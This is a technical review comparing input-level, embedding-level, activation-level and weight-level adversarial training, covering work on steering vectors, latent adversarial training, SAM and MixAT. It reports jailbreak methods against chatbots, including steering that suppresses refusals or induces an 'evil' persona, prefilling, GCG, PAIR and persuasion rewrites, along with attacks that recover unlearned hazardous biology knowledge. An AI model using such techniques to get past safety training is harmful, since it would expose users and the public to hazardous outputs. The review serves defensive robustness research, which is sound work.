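Mishra and colleagues tested steering on Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B. They used one steering vector that suppressed refusals and another that gave the model an "evil" persona, with ten prompts for each. They tried to recover a prompt from the activations using Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm. An activation depends only on the tokens up to its position, so the algorithm tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one that matches, then moves to the next position.

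The algorithm recovered every original prompt from its ordinary activations. With steered activations, it found no match even for the first token. When the researchers took the nearest token at each position instead, they usually got the original prompt back, sometimes with a few tokens changed. Without steering, the model always behaved normally on these prompts. The nearest reachable activation in the worked network was also harmless.

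However, this search considers only prompts of the same length as the original. To test longer ones, the researchers put up to 64 example dialogues, in which the model had complied with harmful requests, before the test request. With 32 or more examples, the Llama model often complied, but its activations moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew. In the other two models the distance changed less, but the activations still didn't come close to the steered ones.

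These tests cover a tiny fraction of possible prompts, and counting prompts can't rule out a close match. Dividing each of 4,096 activation coordinates into ten steps gives $10^{4096}$ cells, and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows that many prompts of about 800 tokens. The activations from all prompts could lie in a small part of the space, but the theorem doesn't establish that they do. Mishra and colleagues leave closeness to future work.

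### Different activations, similar behaviour

A prompt doesn't have to reproduce a steered activation to cause the same behaviour. In another of their tests, the prompt contained a steered reply and an instruction to copy it. The Llama model copied the reply word for word, but its activations still differed from the steered ones. The copy gives the user no new information, because the reply was already in the prompt.

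Prefilling, which controls the start of the reply, is a more practical comparison. The table gives the share of 572 harmful requests that each model answered without a standard refusal phrase. This measure probably overstates harm, because a reply can contain none of those phrases and still be useless.

| Model | No attack | Prefilling | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 55.9% | 99.7% | 100% |
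| Gemma-3-1B | 47.7% | 77.4% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.1% | 96.0% | 98.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3-8B with latent adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 91.0% |

On the ordinary models, steering exposed a weakness that an attacker could also exploit without editing the activations. On the model with latent adversarial training, steering succeeded but prefilling did not. A successful steering attack is therefore a reason to look for an input that causes the same failure, but it doesn't prove that one exists.

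A prompt gives the same next token as the steered model if its activation is less than $\gamma/K$ away from the steered activation. Here $\gamma$ is the logit margin of the steered model's next token over all others, and $K$ is the most that margin can change when the activation moves by one unit. With a margin of 3 and a $K$ of 0.5, for example, the prompt's activation could be almost 6 units away. To reproduce a whole reply, the prompt's activations would have to stay close enough at every token.

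Distance alone is a poor measure of how close two activations are. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, compared prompts that put the same question into different templates. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between the prompts' activations grew from nearly 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the last layers. The gradient of the answer's log probability generally shrank with depth, so a given distance mattered less in later layers. To first order, the change in log probability is at most the distance times the length of the gradient. At a distance of 70, a gradient of length 0.01 allows a change of about 0.7, and one of length 0.1 allows 7. The approximation is rough at such distances, but it explains why two prompts with the same meaning can have distant activations and still produce similar answers.

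### Steering that imitates prompts

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, use prompts with the same meaning as a yardstick. They generate a reply with an instruction in the prompt, such as to be sycophantic, and then run the model on the same reply without the instruction. The difference between the two sets of activations is the shift that the instruction causes. They measure how well a steering method reproduces this shift with

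$$\text{relative error}=\frac{\|\Delta_{\text{prompt}}-\Delta_{\text{steering}}\|}{\|\Delta_{\text{prompt}}\|}$$

Zero means a perfect match, and 1 is the error from not steering at all.

They found that instructions shift some tokens strongly and barely affect others, whereas most steering methods add the same vector to every token. If an instruction shifts a token by 0.5 and steering shifts it by 2 in the same direction, the relative error is (2 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 3. No steering gives a relative error of 1. In Llama-3.2-3B, adding a constant vector at one layer gave an error above 1 at that layer, so it matched the effect of prompting less closely than leaving the activations unchanged. The error fell below 1 in later layers, perhaps because those layers partly undid the unnatural shift.

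Heyman and Vandeputte then trained a method that calculates a separate strength for each token. For an activation $a$, it adds

$$\alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w^\top a+b)\,z$$

where $z$ is the steering direction, $w$ and $b$ determine the strength for that token, and $\alpha$ sets the overall strength. They applied it at every layer and trained it to minimise the squared difference from the prompted activations. From layer 10 onwards in the sycophancy test, its activations were closer to the prompted ones than those from differently worded instructions with the same meaning were. They report similar trends for other models and traits.

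Steering can thus come close to states that prompts produce, even if it never matches one exactly. But this steering method was trained to do so, whereas latent adversarial training searches for the most harmful perturbation, whether or not the result is close to a state that a prompt produces. The steering method also used only one direction per layer, which wasn't enough to imitate some formatting instructions.

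### When an activation bound covers an input bound

Casper and colleagues deliberately include unreachable states. Their method is a relaxation, meaning it replaces a hard-to-search set with a larger one that is easier to search. The reachable activations may form a complicated surface, but a ball around one activation is a simple shape that PGD can search without checking whether an input produces each point.

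The larger set gives a guarantee about inputs under one condition. Let $B_r(x)$ be the set of inputs within $r$ of $x$, and $B_\epsilon(h(x))$ the set of activations within $\epsilon$ of $h(x)$. The condition is

$$h\big(B_r(x)\big)\subseteq B_\epsilon\big(h(x)\big)$$

If the activation ball contains the activation of every permitted input, and the later layers give the right answer everywhere in the ball, then the network is right for all of those inputs. The ball contains all of these activations if the earlier layers stretch no change by more than a factor of $K$ and $Kr\le\epsilon$.

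In the worked network, this gives the input radius of 1.67 found earlier, about three quarters of the true distance to the boundary. An activation radius of 2.89 can't cover a larger input radius, because moving the input from $(3,1)$ to $(1.33,1)$ moves the activation by 2.89.

A network can be robust to input perturbations without being robust to activation perturbations. The same network correctly classifies every input within 2.2 of $(3,1)$. Some of these inputs move the activation by 3.81, yet a change of only 2.89, to an activation that no input produces, is enough to bring the margin to zero.

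For trained networks, the condition is usually unverified. PGD may miss the worst activation, and the stretching factor can change as training updates the earlier layers. In a language model, if each token's nearest neighbor in embedding space is further away than the bound, the ball around a prompt's embeddings contains no other prompt of the same length. A jailbreak that adds or rewrites many words is even further outside the ball, so any protection against jailbreaks must then come from what the model learns from the perturbations.

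### What unreachable states can cost and offer

Training on unreachable states can improve a robustness score without making any input safer. Suppose we add a third of $(1,1,-2)$ to the output weights of the worked network, which gives $(1.33,-0.67,0.33)$. Since $h_1+h_2-2h_3=0$ on the plane, the margin stays the same for every input that keeps all three units on, but the smallest harmful activation change grows from 2.89 to 3.27. Measured activation robustness improves by 13%, although the distance from $(3,1)$ to the nearest boundary input is still 2.24.

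That change does no harm on these inputs. In a large network, protecting states that never occur may take capacity away from ordinary tasks or make the model too cautious. The extra refusals described earlier may be partly an effect of this kind, though they could also come from the choice of training examples.

An activation can also seem unreachable only because nobody has found the input that produces it, as with a trojan whose trigger is unknown. Developers usually can't tell whether a particular failure could be caused by an undiscovered input or by no input at all. Experiments are needed to show how often the two kinds of failure occur together.

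### How well tampering predicts input attacks

Che and colleagues studied this question for evaluation rather than training. They liken tampering to testing a structure under loads greater than it should meet in use. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with eight methods for removing knowledge of hazardous biology and saved eight versions from each. Adding one published tamper-resistant model gave them 65 models in total. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five input attacks and six tampering attacks.

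Three principal components, which are weighted combinations of the attacks' success rates, explained 89% of the variation in how well the 11 attacks worked. This suggests that the attacks largely measured a few shared weaknesses. Part of this agreement may come from the sample, since all the models had the same starting point and many were successive versions from a single training run. The input attacks were strongly correlated with one another (0.78 to 0.97), while the tampering attacks had weaker and more varied correlations.

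The success of embedding and latent attacks was positively correlated with that of the input attacks. The better of two attacks that fine-tuned on harmful data did at least as well as the best of the five input attacks on 64 of the 65 models, so it gave a cautious upper estimate of input attack success. It also matched or beat a private input attack from the UK AI Security Institute on 60 of them. This was a fairer test because most researchers on the project couldn't see the private attack. Pruning and harmless fine-tuning were still useful for predicting that attack's success, but the correlations were weaker overall.

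Tampering attacks give a cautious estimate of how much knowledge input attacks can recover, but that estimate can be far too high. A model trained by representation rerouting answered 26% of the biology questions correctly after unlearning, 28% after the best input attack and 66% after the best tampering attack. For a model trained with Erasure of Language Memory, the figures were 24%, 38% and 71%. Tampering recovered most of the knowledge in both models, but the known input attacks recovered almost none from the representation rerouting model and a moderate amount from the other. Evaluators with only the tampering results would have missed this difference.

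Tampering attacks still helped Che and colleagues predict how well the most successful input attack would work. With four attacks as predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual success was 0.77 when all four were input attacks and 0.83 when the mix included tampering. Including tampering did not consistently improve predictions of how well input attacks would work on average.

They repeated the study with nine versions of the same model, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning again usually beat the input attacks. The success of tampering showed no clear correlation with that of the five input attacks, though nine models are too few to tell whether one exists. It did correlate well with the success of a private multi-turn attack. These results support using tampering as a warning of possible weaknesses in this family of models, but they don't show that training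 against tampering would remove the weaknesses that prompts can exploit.

### Why embedding perturbations may protect against token attacks

Fu and Wang's theorem links embedding perturbations to robustness against changed inputs. Their simplified transformer receives $N$ examples, each a vector $x_i$ and a number $y_i$, and predicts the number for a new vector $x_q$. The same unknown linear rule generates all the numbers. The model multiplies each vector by an embedding matrix, and training perturbs the resulting embeddings by up to $\epsilon$. At test time, an attacker instead changes the vectors in the last $M$ examples by up to $\rho$ each.

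The mechanism is easiest to see in one dimension. If the inputs have variance 1, the embedding multiplies them by $a$, and there are many examples, the solution in Fu and Wang's analysis reduces to

$$\hat y=\frac{a^2}{a^2+\epsilon^2}\left(\frac1N\sum_i x_iy_i\right)x_q$$

The average in brackets estimates the slope of the linear rule. Training with $\epsilon=0$ uses this estimate in full. With $a=1$ and $\epsilon=1$, the model halves the estimate, which also halves the effect of any change an attacker makes to the estimate.

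Suppose the true slope is 2, $x_q$ is 1, and the attacker can move the average up or down by 4. A model trained without embedding perturbations has a worst error of 4. With them, the prediction ranges from −1 to 3, so the worst error falls to 3. But the error without an attack rises from 0 to 1, because the model now predicts 1 instead of 2. If the attacker can move the average by only 1, the model trained with perturbations has a worst error of 1.5, compared with 1 for the model trained without them. In this example, the perturbations protect the model by making it respond less to its context, which lowers the worst error only when attacks are large.

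In the general theorem, the upper bound on the error under attack is the sum of a constant and a term proportional to the factor from the earlier discussion of relative bounds, multiplied by $1+M\rho^2/N^2$. Raising $\epsilon$ shrinks this term for any $\rho$, so the result doesn't require the embedding ball to contain the attacker's changes. The constant still matters, however. As $\epsilon$ grows without limit, the one-dimensional model predicts zero for every input, which makes it immune to attack but useless. Lowering the upper bound also doesn't guarantee a lower error.

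Unlike a chatbot, the model solves linear regression and has linear attention, without the softmax that real transformers use. The proof minimises an upper bound on the adversarial loss instead of the loss itself, and assumes that embeddings have no more dimensions than the inputs. The theorem's attacker can change inputs continuously, whereas a real attacker has to replace whole tokens. Fu and Wang argue that the comparison is still reasonable because a language model's embedding layer is also a matrix multiplication, if each token is written as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Replacing a token then changes the input by a distance of $\sqrt2$. The theorem's attacker could make that change if $\rho$ were large enough, but these token vectors don't follow the normal distribution that the theorem assumes.

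On real models, protection carries over from embeddings to tokens, though unevenly. Ordinary embedding-space training reduced the success rate of GCG from 84.6% to 12.6% on Vicuna-7B, but only from 41.0% to 23.6% on Llama-2-7B. It could also make a model much less useful. The share of Mistral-7B's answers that an automatic judge preferred to a reference model's fell from 91.0% to 15.8%.

Fu and Wang's penalty for uneven stretching also had mixed results. Compared with ordinary embedding-space training, it raised Vicuna's preference score from 36.7% to 65.1%, but also raised PAIR's success rate from 7.8% to 16.0%. On Llama-2-7B, it reduced PAIR's success rate from 13.4% to 4.6% with little downside. On Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the preference score from 45.7% to 29.7% and reduced the success of some attacks but not others.

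The versions with the penalty also used a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.5 for the adversarial part of the loss, so some of the differences may come from this weight rather than from the singular values. Changing the strength of the penalty had no consistent effect.

All of these runs used the same embedding bound of 0.05, so they don't test the theorem's main prediction about $\epsilon$. The Gemma runs by Xhonneux and colleagues come closer because they varied the bound. The models became less useful at larger bounds, as one would expect if training makes a model less responsive to its prompt.

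## Whether robustness to weight changes protects against input changes

SAM takes much less computation than adversarial training and usually raises clean accuracy instead of lowering it. If resistance to weight changes also protected a network against altered inputs, developers could use SAM to get some of the benefit of adversarial training.

### The argument from a single layer

If a network's later layers tolerate every small change $\Delta x$ that a weight perturbation makes to a linear layer's output, they should also tolerate a change $W\delta$ of similar length from an input perturbation. *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) starts from the simplest case, in which making the input 1% larger has the same effect as making the weight 1% larger. *Regularizing Neural Networks via Adversarial Model Perturbation* (Zheng, Zhang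 and Mao, 2020) argues that weight perturbation should keep training examples away from the decision boundary. Its method closely resembles SAM, but its purpose was to prevent overfitting, not to resist attacks.

Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, made the argument precise. Let $u$ be the gradient of the output with respect to $W_1x$, the result of the first layer's multiplication. The gradient with respect to the first-layer weights is then $ux^\top$, and the gradient with respect to the input is $W_1^\top u$. It follows that

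$$\|\nabla_x f\|\le\frac{\|W_1\|}{\|x\|}\,\|\nabla_{W_1}f\|$$

where $\|W_1\|$ is the most the first layer can stretch a vector. In the worked network, the right-hand side is $\sqrt3\times\sqrt{30}/\sqrt{10}=3$, and the true input gradient has length 2.24. Dividing the margin of 5 by 3 gives an input distance of 1.67, the same as the chain-rule bound. Multiplying the first layer by 10 and dividing the next by 10 doesn't affect the result, because $\|W_1\|$ grows as much as the weight gradient shrinks.

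If a network trained with a squared-error loss fits every training example exactly, the total curvature of the loss equals the average squared weight gradient. A flat minimum therefore limits the average squared input gradient at the training examples, provided the first-layer weights are not too large. Ma and Ying found a strong correlation between the two gradients in a small network trained on pictures of clothing and a larger one trained on CIFAR-10. But the average can be small even if the input gradient is very large at a few examples, and extending the result beyond the training examples requires a further assumption about how smoothly the output depends on the weights.

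### The duality theorem

*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* compares input changes with changes to all the parameters. Let $J_x$ and $J_\theta$ be the matrices of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to the input and the parameters. To first order, a parameter change $\Delta$ matches an input change $\delta$ if

$$J_\theta\Delta=J_x\delta$$

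The right-hand side has length at most $\sigma^x_{\max}\|\delta\|$, where $\sigma^x_{\max}$ is the largest singular value of $J_x$. Producing an output change of length 1 takes a parameter change of length at most $1/\sigma^\theta_{\min}$, where $\sigma^\theta_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of $J_\theta$. The theorem therefore states that every input perturbation of length up to $\gamma$ has a matching parameter perturbation of length at most

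$$\max_x\left(\frac{\sigma^x_{\max}}{\sigma^\theta_{\min}}\right)\gamma$$

The maximum is over the examples in the dataset. The ratio for the opposite direction, matching a parameter change with an input change, is $\sigma^\theta_{\max}/\sigma^x_{\min}$. The paper concludes that if the loss is low everywhere within the parameter radius, it is also low for every input perturbation of size up to $\gamma$.

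In the worked network the margin is the only output, so each matrix has one singular value, the length of its gradient. This length is 2.24 for the input and 7.68 for the weights of both layers, so a weight change of about 0.29 can move the margin as much as an input change of 1.

In other networks the radius can be very large. If $\sigma^x_{\max}=2$ and $\gamma=0.1$, the radius is 0.05 when $\sigma^\theta_{\min}=4$, but 20 when $\sigma^\theta_{\min}=0.01$, and it grows without limit as $\sigma^\theta_{\min}$ approaches zero. Trainable biases on the logits prevent this because they shift the outputs directly, which keeps $\sigma^\theta_{\min}$ at 1 or above. Even then, the radius grows with $\sigma^x_{\max}$, which is large in networks that are very sensitive to their inputs. SAM searches within a fixed radius, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that radius to be large enough.

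The matching weight change also differs from one input to the next, whereas SAM limits the average loss under one change shared by all inputs. Suppose the average loss over a batch of 128 images never exceeds 0.01 within the radius. At the weight change that matches an attack on one image, that image's loss could still reach 1.28 if the other losses were zero. The correct class would then have a probability of only 28%, so the attack could succeed. The paper's conclusion requires each example's loss to stay low, which a low average doesn't ensure.

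The argument also holds only locally, because it relies on a Taylor expansion, which is accurate only for small changes. The theorem's radius therefore doesn't always suffice, although the theorem is stated as if it does. Take $f(x;\theta)=\theta x^2$ at $x=0.1$ and $\theta=1$. The derivative of $f$ is 0.2 with respect to $x$ and 0.01 with respect to $\theta$, so the theorem gives a radius of 20 for an input change of 1. Moving the input to 1.1 raises the output from 0.01 to 1.21, and matching that output with the input kept at 0.1 requires a parameter change of 120.

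### Flat regions where the network is wrong

Walter and colleagues derived a formula that explains how an attacked image can lie in a flat region. For one example, their measure of sharpness at the last layer is

$$\|w\|^2\,\|\phi\|^2\sum_j\hat y_j(1-\hat y_j)$$

Here $w$ is the layer's weights, $\phi$ is the activation entering it, and $\hat y_j$ is the predicted probability of class $j$. The formula doesn't include the correct label, so with two classes, the sum is 0.5 when the network is undecided and about 0.02 when it gives one class a probability of 99%, even if that class is wrong. In their experiments, gradient-based attacks tended to move images out of sharp regions and into large flat ones where the network was confidently wrong. They conclude that flatness gives robustness only near the point where it is measured.

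They also derived a radius within which the loss should rise only slightly. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, showed that this result leaves out a first-order term. At a minimum of the average loss, the gradients of the individual examples cancel, but each can still be large. In Opazo's counterexample, three training examples have the same input, 1. Two belong to one class and the third to another, so the best classifier gives the first class a probability of two thirds. Moving the input to 0.99 raises the loss on an example of the first class by 0.0023, over 210 times what the formula allows.

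The missing term matters in trained networks too. Opazo shifted the last hidden activation of five CIFAR-10 classifiers in the direction that raised the loss fastest. For shifts of up to 0.3% of the activation's length, the loss rose by more than the curvature term alone in all 10,240 combinations of image and classifier. Opazo's corrected bound on the increase is

$$\|d\|\,\|g\|+\frac{D^2}{8}\|d\|^2$$

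where $d$ is the change in the activation, $g$ is the gradient of the loss there, and $D$ is the largest distance between two classes' weight vectors. This bound covers activation changes of any size. To cover input changes, it also needs a limit on how much the earlier layers can stretch them.

### SAM without adversarial examples

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested whether SAM alone makes image classifiers harder to fool. The table gives their results for a small residual network on CIFAR-100. Robust accuracy is accuracy against AutoAttack with an $\ell_2$ bound of 32/255. SGD and Adam are two standard optimisers, and $\rho$ is the length of SAM's uphill step.

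| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, Adam | 76.0% | 3.4% |
| Ordinary, SGD | 76.5% | 11.4% |
| SAM, $\rho=0.1$ | 77.7% | 19.6% |
| SAM, $\rho=0.4$ | 78.7% | 25.4% |
| SAM, $\rho=0.5$ | 77.8% | 30.1% |
| $\ell_2$ adversarial training, bound 16/255 | 74.3% | 57.9% |
| $\ell_2$ adversarial training, bound 128/255 | 64.2% | 57.5% |

The classifier trained with SAM scored 14 points higher than one trained with SGD, a substantial improvement with no loss of clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues emphasise the larger rise from 3.4% to 25.4%, which uses Adam as the baseline.

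They propose SAM as a substitute for adversarial training when clean accuracy matters more than robustness, but their own results weaken that case. Adversarial training with the 128/255 bound lowers clean accuracy by 12 points relative to SGD. With the 16/255 bound, it lowers clean accuracy by only about two points and produces a model more than twice as robust as SAM with $\rho=0.4$. SAM's clearest advantage is that it needs much less computation.

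The attack was also weak. Its $\ell_2$ bound of 32/255 limits perturbations to a length of 0.125, while changing every pixel value by the leaderboard's 8/255 gives a length about 14 times as large. The attack still made the SAM classifier with $\rho=0.4$ mislabel about two thirds of the images it normally classified correctly. Under an $\ell_\infty$ bound of 1/255, the classifier's accuracy against PGD was 29.5%. At 8/255 its accuracy can't be higher, since the larger bound allows all the same perturbations, and is probably far lower. Ordinary training gives 0% accuracy at that bound even on CIFAR-10, which is easier.

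The benefit varied between networks and tasks. On CIFAR-10, SAM raised robust accuracy by only 2.4 points for a wide residual network and 2.9 for a vision transformer. Against common corruptions such as fog and snow, a small residual network scored 32.6% with SAM and 34.9% with SGD, although two variants of SAM did slightly better than SGD.

SAM also made a small language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative more robust to word-replacement attacks. One attack's success rate fell from 22.7% to 17.1% and another's from 84.1% to 74.5%, with no loss of ordinary accuracy. Training on examples from the second attack reduced its success rate further, to 71.7%, but barely affected the first attack's.

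*Softly Induced Functional Simplicity* (Glowacki, 2026) tested random noise instead of attacks. The task was to identify the particles that produced a spray of debris in a collider. Training penalised a network for changing its output when the data underwent a transformation from relativity theory. The largest curvature of the loss was 8% of that in an unpenalised network, and the penalised network was less sensitive to noise in the particles' momentum. But the penalty acts on inputs, so it could have made the loss flatter and the network more robust without the flatness causing the robustness.

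### The robust-feature model

Zhang and colleagues explain SAM's effect with a simple classification problem. The label $y$ is 1 or −1. The first feature equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise, and a small perturbation cannot reverse its sign. Each of $n$ other features equals $\eta y$ plus random noise with variance 1, where $\eta$ is small. Each of these features predicts $y$ only weakly, but together they can predict it very well. An attacker who shifts each of them by slightly more than $\eta$ in the direction opposite to $y$ makes them indicate, on average, the wrong label.

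The measure of robustness in this model is the classifier's weight on the first feature divided by its total weight on the others. Ordinary training gives

$$R=\frac{\ln p-\ln(1-p)}{2n\eta}$$

Adversarial training with an $\ell_\infty$ bound $\epsilon$ below $\eta$ replaces $\eta$ with $\eta-\epsilon$, because the attacker can weaken every small clue by $\epsilon$. SAM with a small weight bound $\epsilon$ multiplies $R$ by about $1+\tfrac23\epsilon^2$. Both methods therefore make the classifier rely more on the feature that is hard to reverse.

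With $p=0.9$, $n=100$ and $\eta=0.1$, ordinary training gives $R=0.11$, and adversarial training with an input bound of 0.05 doubles it. Raising $R$ by 1% takes an input bound of about 0.001 with adversarial training or a weight bound of about 0.12 with SAM. SAM needs the larger bound because its effect depends on $\epsilon^2$, while the effect of adversarial training is roughly proportional to $\epsilon$ when $\epsilon$ is small. This is probably because ordinary training has already found the weights with the lowest average loss, so small weight changes have no first-order effect on that loss.

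These numbers depend on the scale of the weights, as with any fixed weight bound. Still, the model correctly predicts the trend in the CIFAR-100 results, where a larger $\rho$ gave more robustness. But it doesn't show that deep networks divide their features so neatly, or that SAM affects them this way.

### Attacking inputs and weights together

Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, tested whether protection carries over in either direction. They trained networks with four layers on MNIST and attacked the images and the weights at the same time. Each of the attack's 100 steps computes the gradient of the loss with respect to both, moves every pixel by 0.01 and every weight by 0.0005 in the harmful direction, and then returns each to its own bound. In a single linear layer, the result is

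$$(W+\Delta)(x+\delta)=Wx+W\delta+\Delta x+\Delta\delta$$

The last term appears only when both change, so separate tests of inputs and weights can miss some of the damage.

A network adversarially trained on images was less robust to weight changes than an ordinary network. A network trained to resist weight changes was only slightly more robust to altered images than the ordinary one. Combining adversarial training with a penalty on how much weight changes could alter the margin gave the best results. Tsai and colleagues measured accuracy over a range of bounds on input and weight changes and summarised it as an area under the curve. The combined method increased this area by about 24% over adversarial training alone.

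The inequality from Ma and Ying helps explain why adversarial training on inputs can leave the weights fragile. A small weight gradient implies a small input gradient if $\|W_1\|/\|x\|$ is moderate, but the converse doesn't hold. For example, suppose two hidden units both compute $x$ for positive $x$, and the network outputs the first minus the second. The output is zero for every positive $x$, but changing either unit's weight changes it. Adversarial training can favor this kind of cancellation because it doesn't perturb the weights.

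We can infer less about SAM from the weak result in the other direction, because the method used to train that network to resist weight changes did not include SAM's uphill step. It penalised a theoretical upper limit on the change in the margin, with terms for both weight changes and small input changes. Such limits can be far larger than the real change, so the penalty may have constrained the wrong quantities.

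### Larger weight perturbations

Weight perturbation can also reduce input robustness. In *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) varied the bound on adversarial weight perturbation from zero to eight times its usual value. Small bounds raised the best robust accuracy a CIFAR-10 classifier reached during training, but large ones reduced it considerably.

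They suggest that the network has limited capacity, so making it resist large weight changes takes away some of its input robustness. They also found that perturbing the weights to raise the loss on attacked images that the network already handled well was enough to prevent robust overfitting. Perturbing them to raise the loss on images that the network still handled poorly didn't prevent overfitting and made robustness worse.

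Their method therefore uses only attacked images whose loss is below a threshold (1.7 for CIFAR-10). It takes up to ten steps to find a weight perturbation, and stops early once every image's loss exceeds the threshold. Under 20-step PGD, a small residual network's best robust accuracy was 52.3% with adversarial training alone, 55.5% with ordinary adversarial weight perturbation and 58.6% with the new method.

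The new method seems to help, but the size of its gain over ordinary weight perturbation depends on the attack. On a wide residual network with PGD training, the gain was 4.3 points under PGD but only 0.8 points under an attack that works directly on the logit margin. With TRADES training, the gains were 1.3 and 2.2 points, respectively.

The capacity explanation is plausible, but these experiments don't isolate it. Early in training, most attacked images have a loss above the threshold, so the method perturbs the weights little or not at all. This resembles the ramped training that Jacobson and colleagues used for analog chips, where learning stalled if weight perturbations were large from the start. The results could therefore come from this gradual start instead of from capacity. If capacity is the cause, wider networks should tolerate larger weight perturbations without losing input robustness.

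### Perturbation size, task and joint training

Weight perturbation adds the most input robustness when a network has had no adversarial training on inputs. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, SAM with $\rho=0.4$ reached 51.8% robust accuracy, compared with 31.7% for SGD. Adding weight perturbation to $\ell_2$ adversarial training raised robust accuracy only from 84.8% to 86.3%. With $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training, robust accuracy rose from 79.5% to 80.1%, and clean accuracy fell from 84.5% to 82.0%. These gains may be smaller because adversarial training on inputs has already reduced the network's reliance on features that are easy to reverse, so weight perturbation can help mainly by limiting robust overfitting.

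That would also fit the results of *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021), which found that among networks trained with different kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the more robust ones tended to have flatter minima. The study measured how much weight changes raised the loss on attacked images. Its results don't necessarily conflict with Tsai and colleagues' finding on MNIST that adversarial training made weights more fragile, because Tsai and colleagues compared an adversarially trained network with an ordinary one.

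SAM's robustness gains come from input attacks with small bounds, where the first-order link between weights and inputs is most likely to hold. Adversarial weight perturbation has improved accuracy against attacks bounded at 8/255, but it also trains on attacked images. Testing SAM classifiers at gradually larger input bounds, alongside classifiers trained adversarially with small bounds, would show how large an attack weight perturbation alone can protect against.

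## Direct comparisons of input-level and activation-level training

The cleanest way to compare input-level and activation-level training is to train the same model on the same task and change only where the training acts. Casper and colleagues compared pixels with a hidden layer in an image classifier this way, and Sheshadri and colleagues compared embeddings with deeper layers in chatbots. Studies that compare text with activations in language models have produced conflicting results about which works better, partly because many changed several things at once.

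### What a fair comparison needs

Researchers comparing input-level and activation-level training should give each method the same training examples and the same amount of computation, and tune each method's perturbation bound separately. They should also compare models that are about equally useful, because a model can resist every jailbreak by refusing all requests.

The attack used for testing matters as much as the training. Adaptive attacks have weakened several activation-based defences, so testing only against a fixed set of old attacks can make a defence look much better than it is.

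A weak attack can make a network look more robust than it is. This happens under gradient masking, when the network's gradients no longer lead the attack to a nearby decision boundary. Suppose we multiply the output weights of the earlier three-unit network by 100. No prediction changes, and the boundary point nearest to the input $(3,1)$ is still $(2,-1)$, which is 2.24 away. But the margin grows from 5 to 500, and the gradient of the logistic loss becomes proportional to about $e^{-500}$, which rounds to zero in single precision. PGD on this loss never moves the input, so the network appears robust at $(3,1)$ under any bound. An attack that instead follows the gradient of the margin goes straight to $(2,-1)$.

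Researchers can catch this by raising the bound until an attack should succeed, or by trying attacks that don't use gradients. For a chatbot, one such attack uses a second language model that learns from the defended model's replies which prompts work.

### An early comparison in sentiment classification

In *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. Three of their training methods replaced words in the reviews, and two perturbed the embeddings. They then tested every model with four attacks that replace words.

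The table gives results for models trained on IMDB film reviews. The plain PGD version represents embedding perturbation. Yelp reviews are mostly about businesses, so results on them show how well a model handles less familiar text.

| Training | Average attack success | IMDB accuracy | Yelp accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.8% | 93.5% | 91.2% | 79 min |
| Word replacement (three methods) | 49.2–59.5% | 92.6–92.7% | 89.2–90.0% | 1,494–1,601 min |
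| Embedding perturbation | 66.2% | 93.8% | 92.1% | 158 min |
| Back-translation | 41.6% | 93.4% | 91.5% | 211 min |

Word replacement made the models more robust, while embedding perturbation made them more accurate on new text. On IMDB, embedding perturbation left the model slightly easier to attack than ordinary training did. On a set of shorter reviews, embedding perturbation lowered average attack success from 62.0% to 60.5%, and word replacement lowered it to between 56.1% and 57.2%.

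The comparison favoured word replacement because its models were trained on the same kind of change that the attacks made. The embedding methods used only three PGD steps and one small bound, 0.003, and a larger bound might have made them more robust. But word replacement took about ten times as long as the embedding methods.

Back-translation, which translates a review into another language and back, gave the best robustness on IMDB even though it doesn't search for harmful changes. Variety in the training text may therefore have mattered more than the choice of space.

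Neither input-level nor activation-level training covers every attack. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), which studies models that rank or grade texts, found that neither robustness to word substitutions nor robustness to PGD protected well against attacks that insert extra content.

### Combining rewritten prompts with embedding perturbations

*MixAT* compares training on text, on embeddings and on both. Its combined method, also called MixAT, first rewrites a harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, such as an appeal to authority. It then searches for the worst embedding perturbation around the rewritten request. The training examples come from the set

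$$\{E(x')+\delta:\ x'\in R(x),\ \|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon\}$$

where $R(x)$ contains the rewritten versions of the request $x$ and $E$ turns text into embeddings. By default, half the training batches use rewritten requests and half use the originals, all with embedding perturbations. A simpler variant, DualAT, alternates between rewritten text and perturbed embeddings but never applies both to the same example.

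The table shows results for Zephyr-7B on 40 harmful requests. In the worst case, a request counts as broken if any of seven kinds of attack succeeds, which is the right measure for an attacker who can try them all. The harmless requests are 250 questions that sound harmful but aren't.

| Training | Rewriting attack | GCG | Worst case | Harmless requests answered | Cost (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
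| None | 87.5% | 85.0% | 100% | 98.8% | – |
| Rewritten text only | 2.5% | 55.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% | 9 |
| Embeddings only | 25.0% | 12.5% | 67.5% | 50.0% | 20 |
| DualAT | 2.5% | 10.0% | 22.5% | 47.2% | – |
| MixAT | 0.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% | 11 |
| MixAT with some GCG training | 0.0% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% | 80 |

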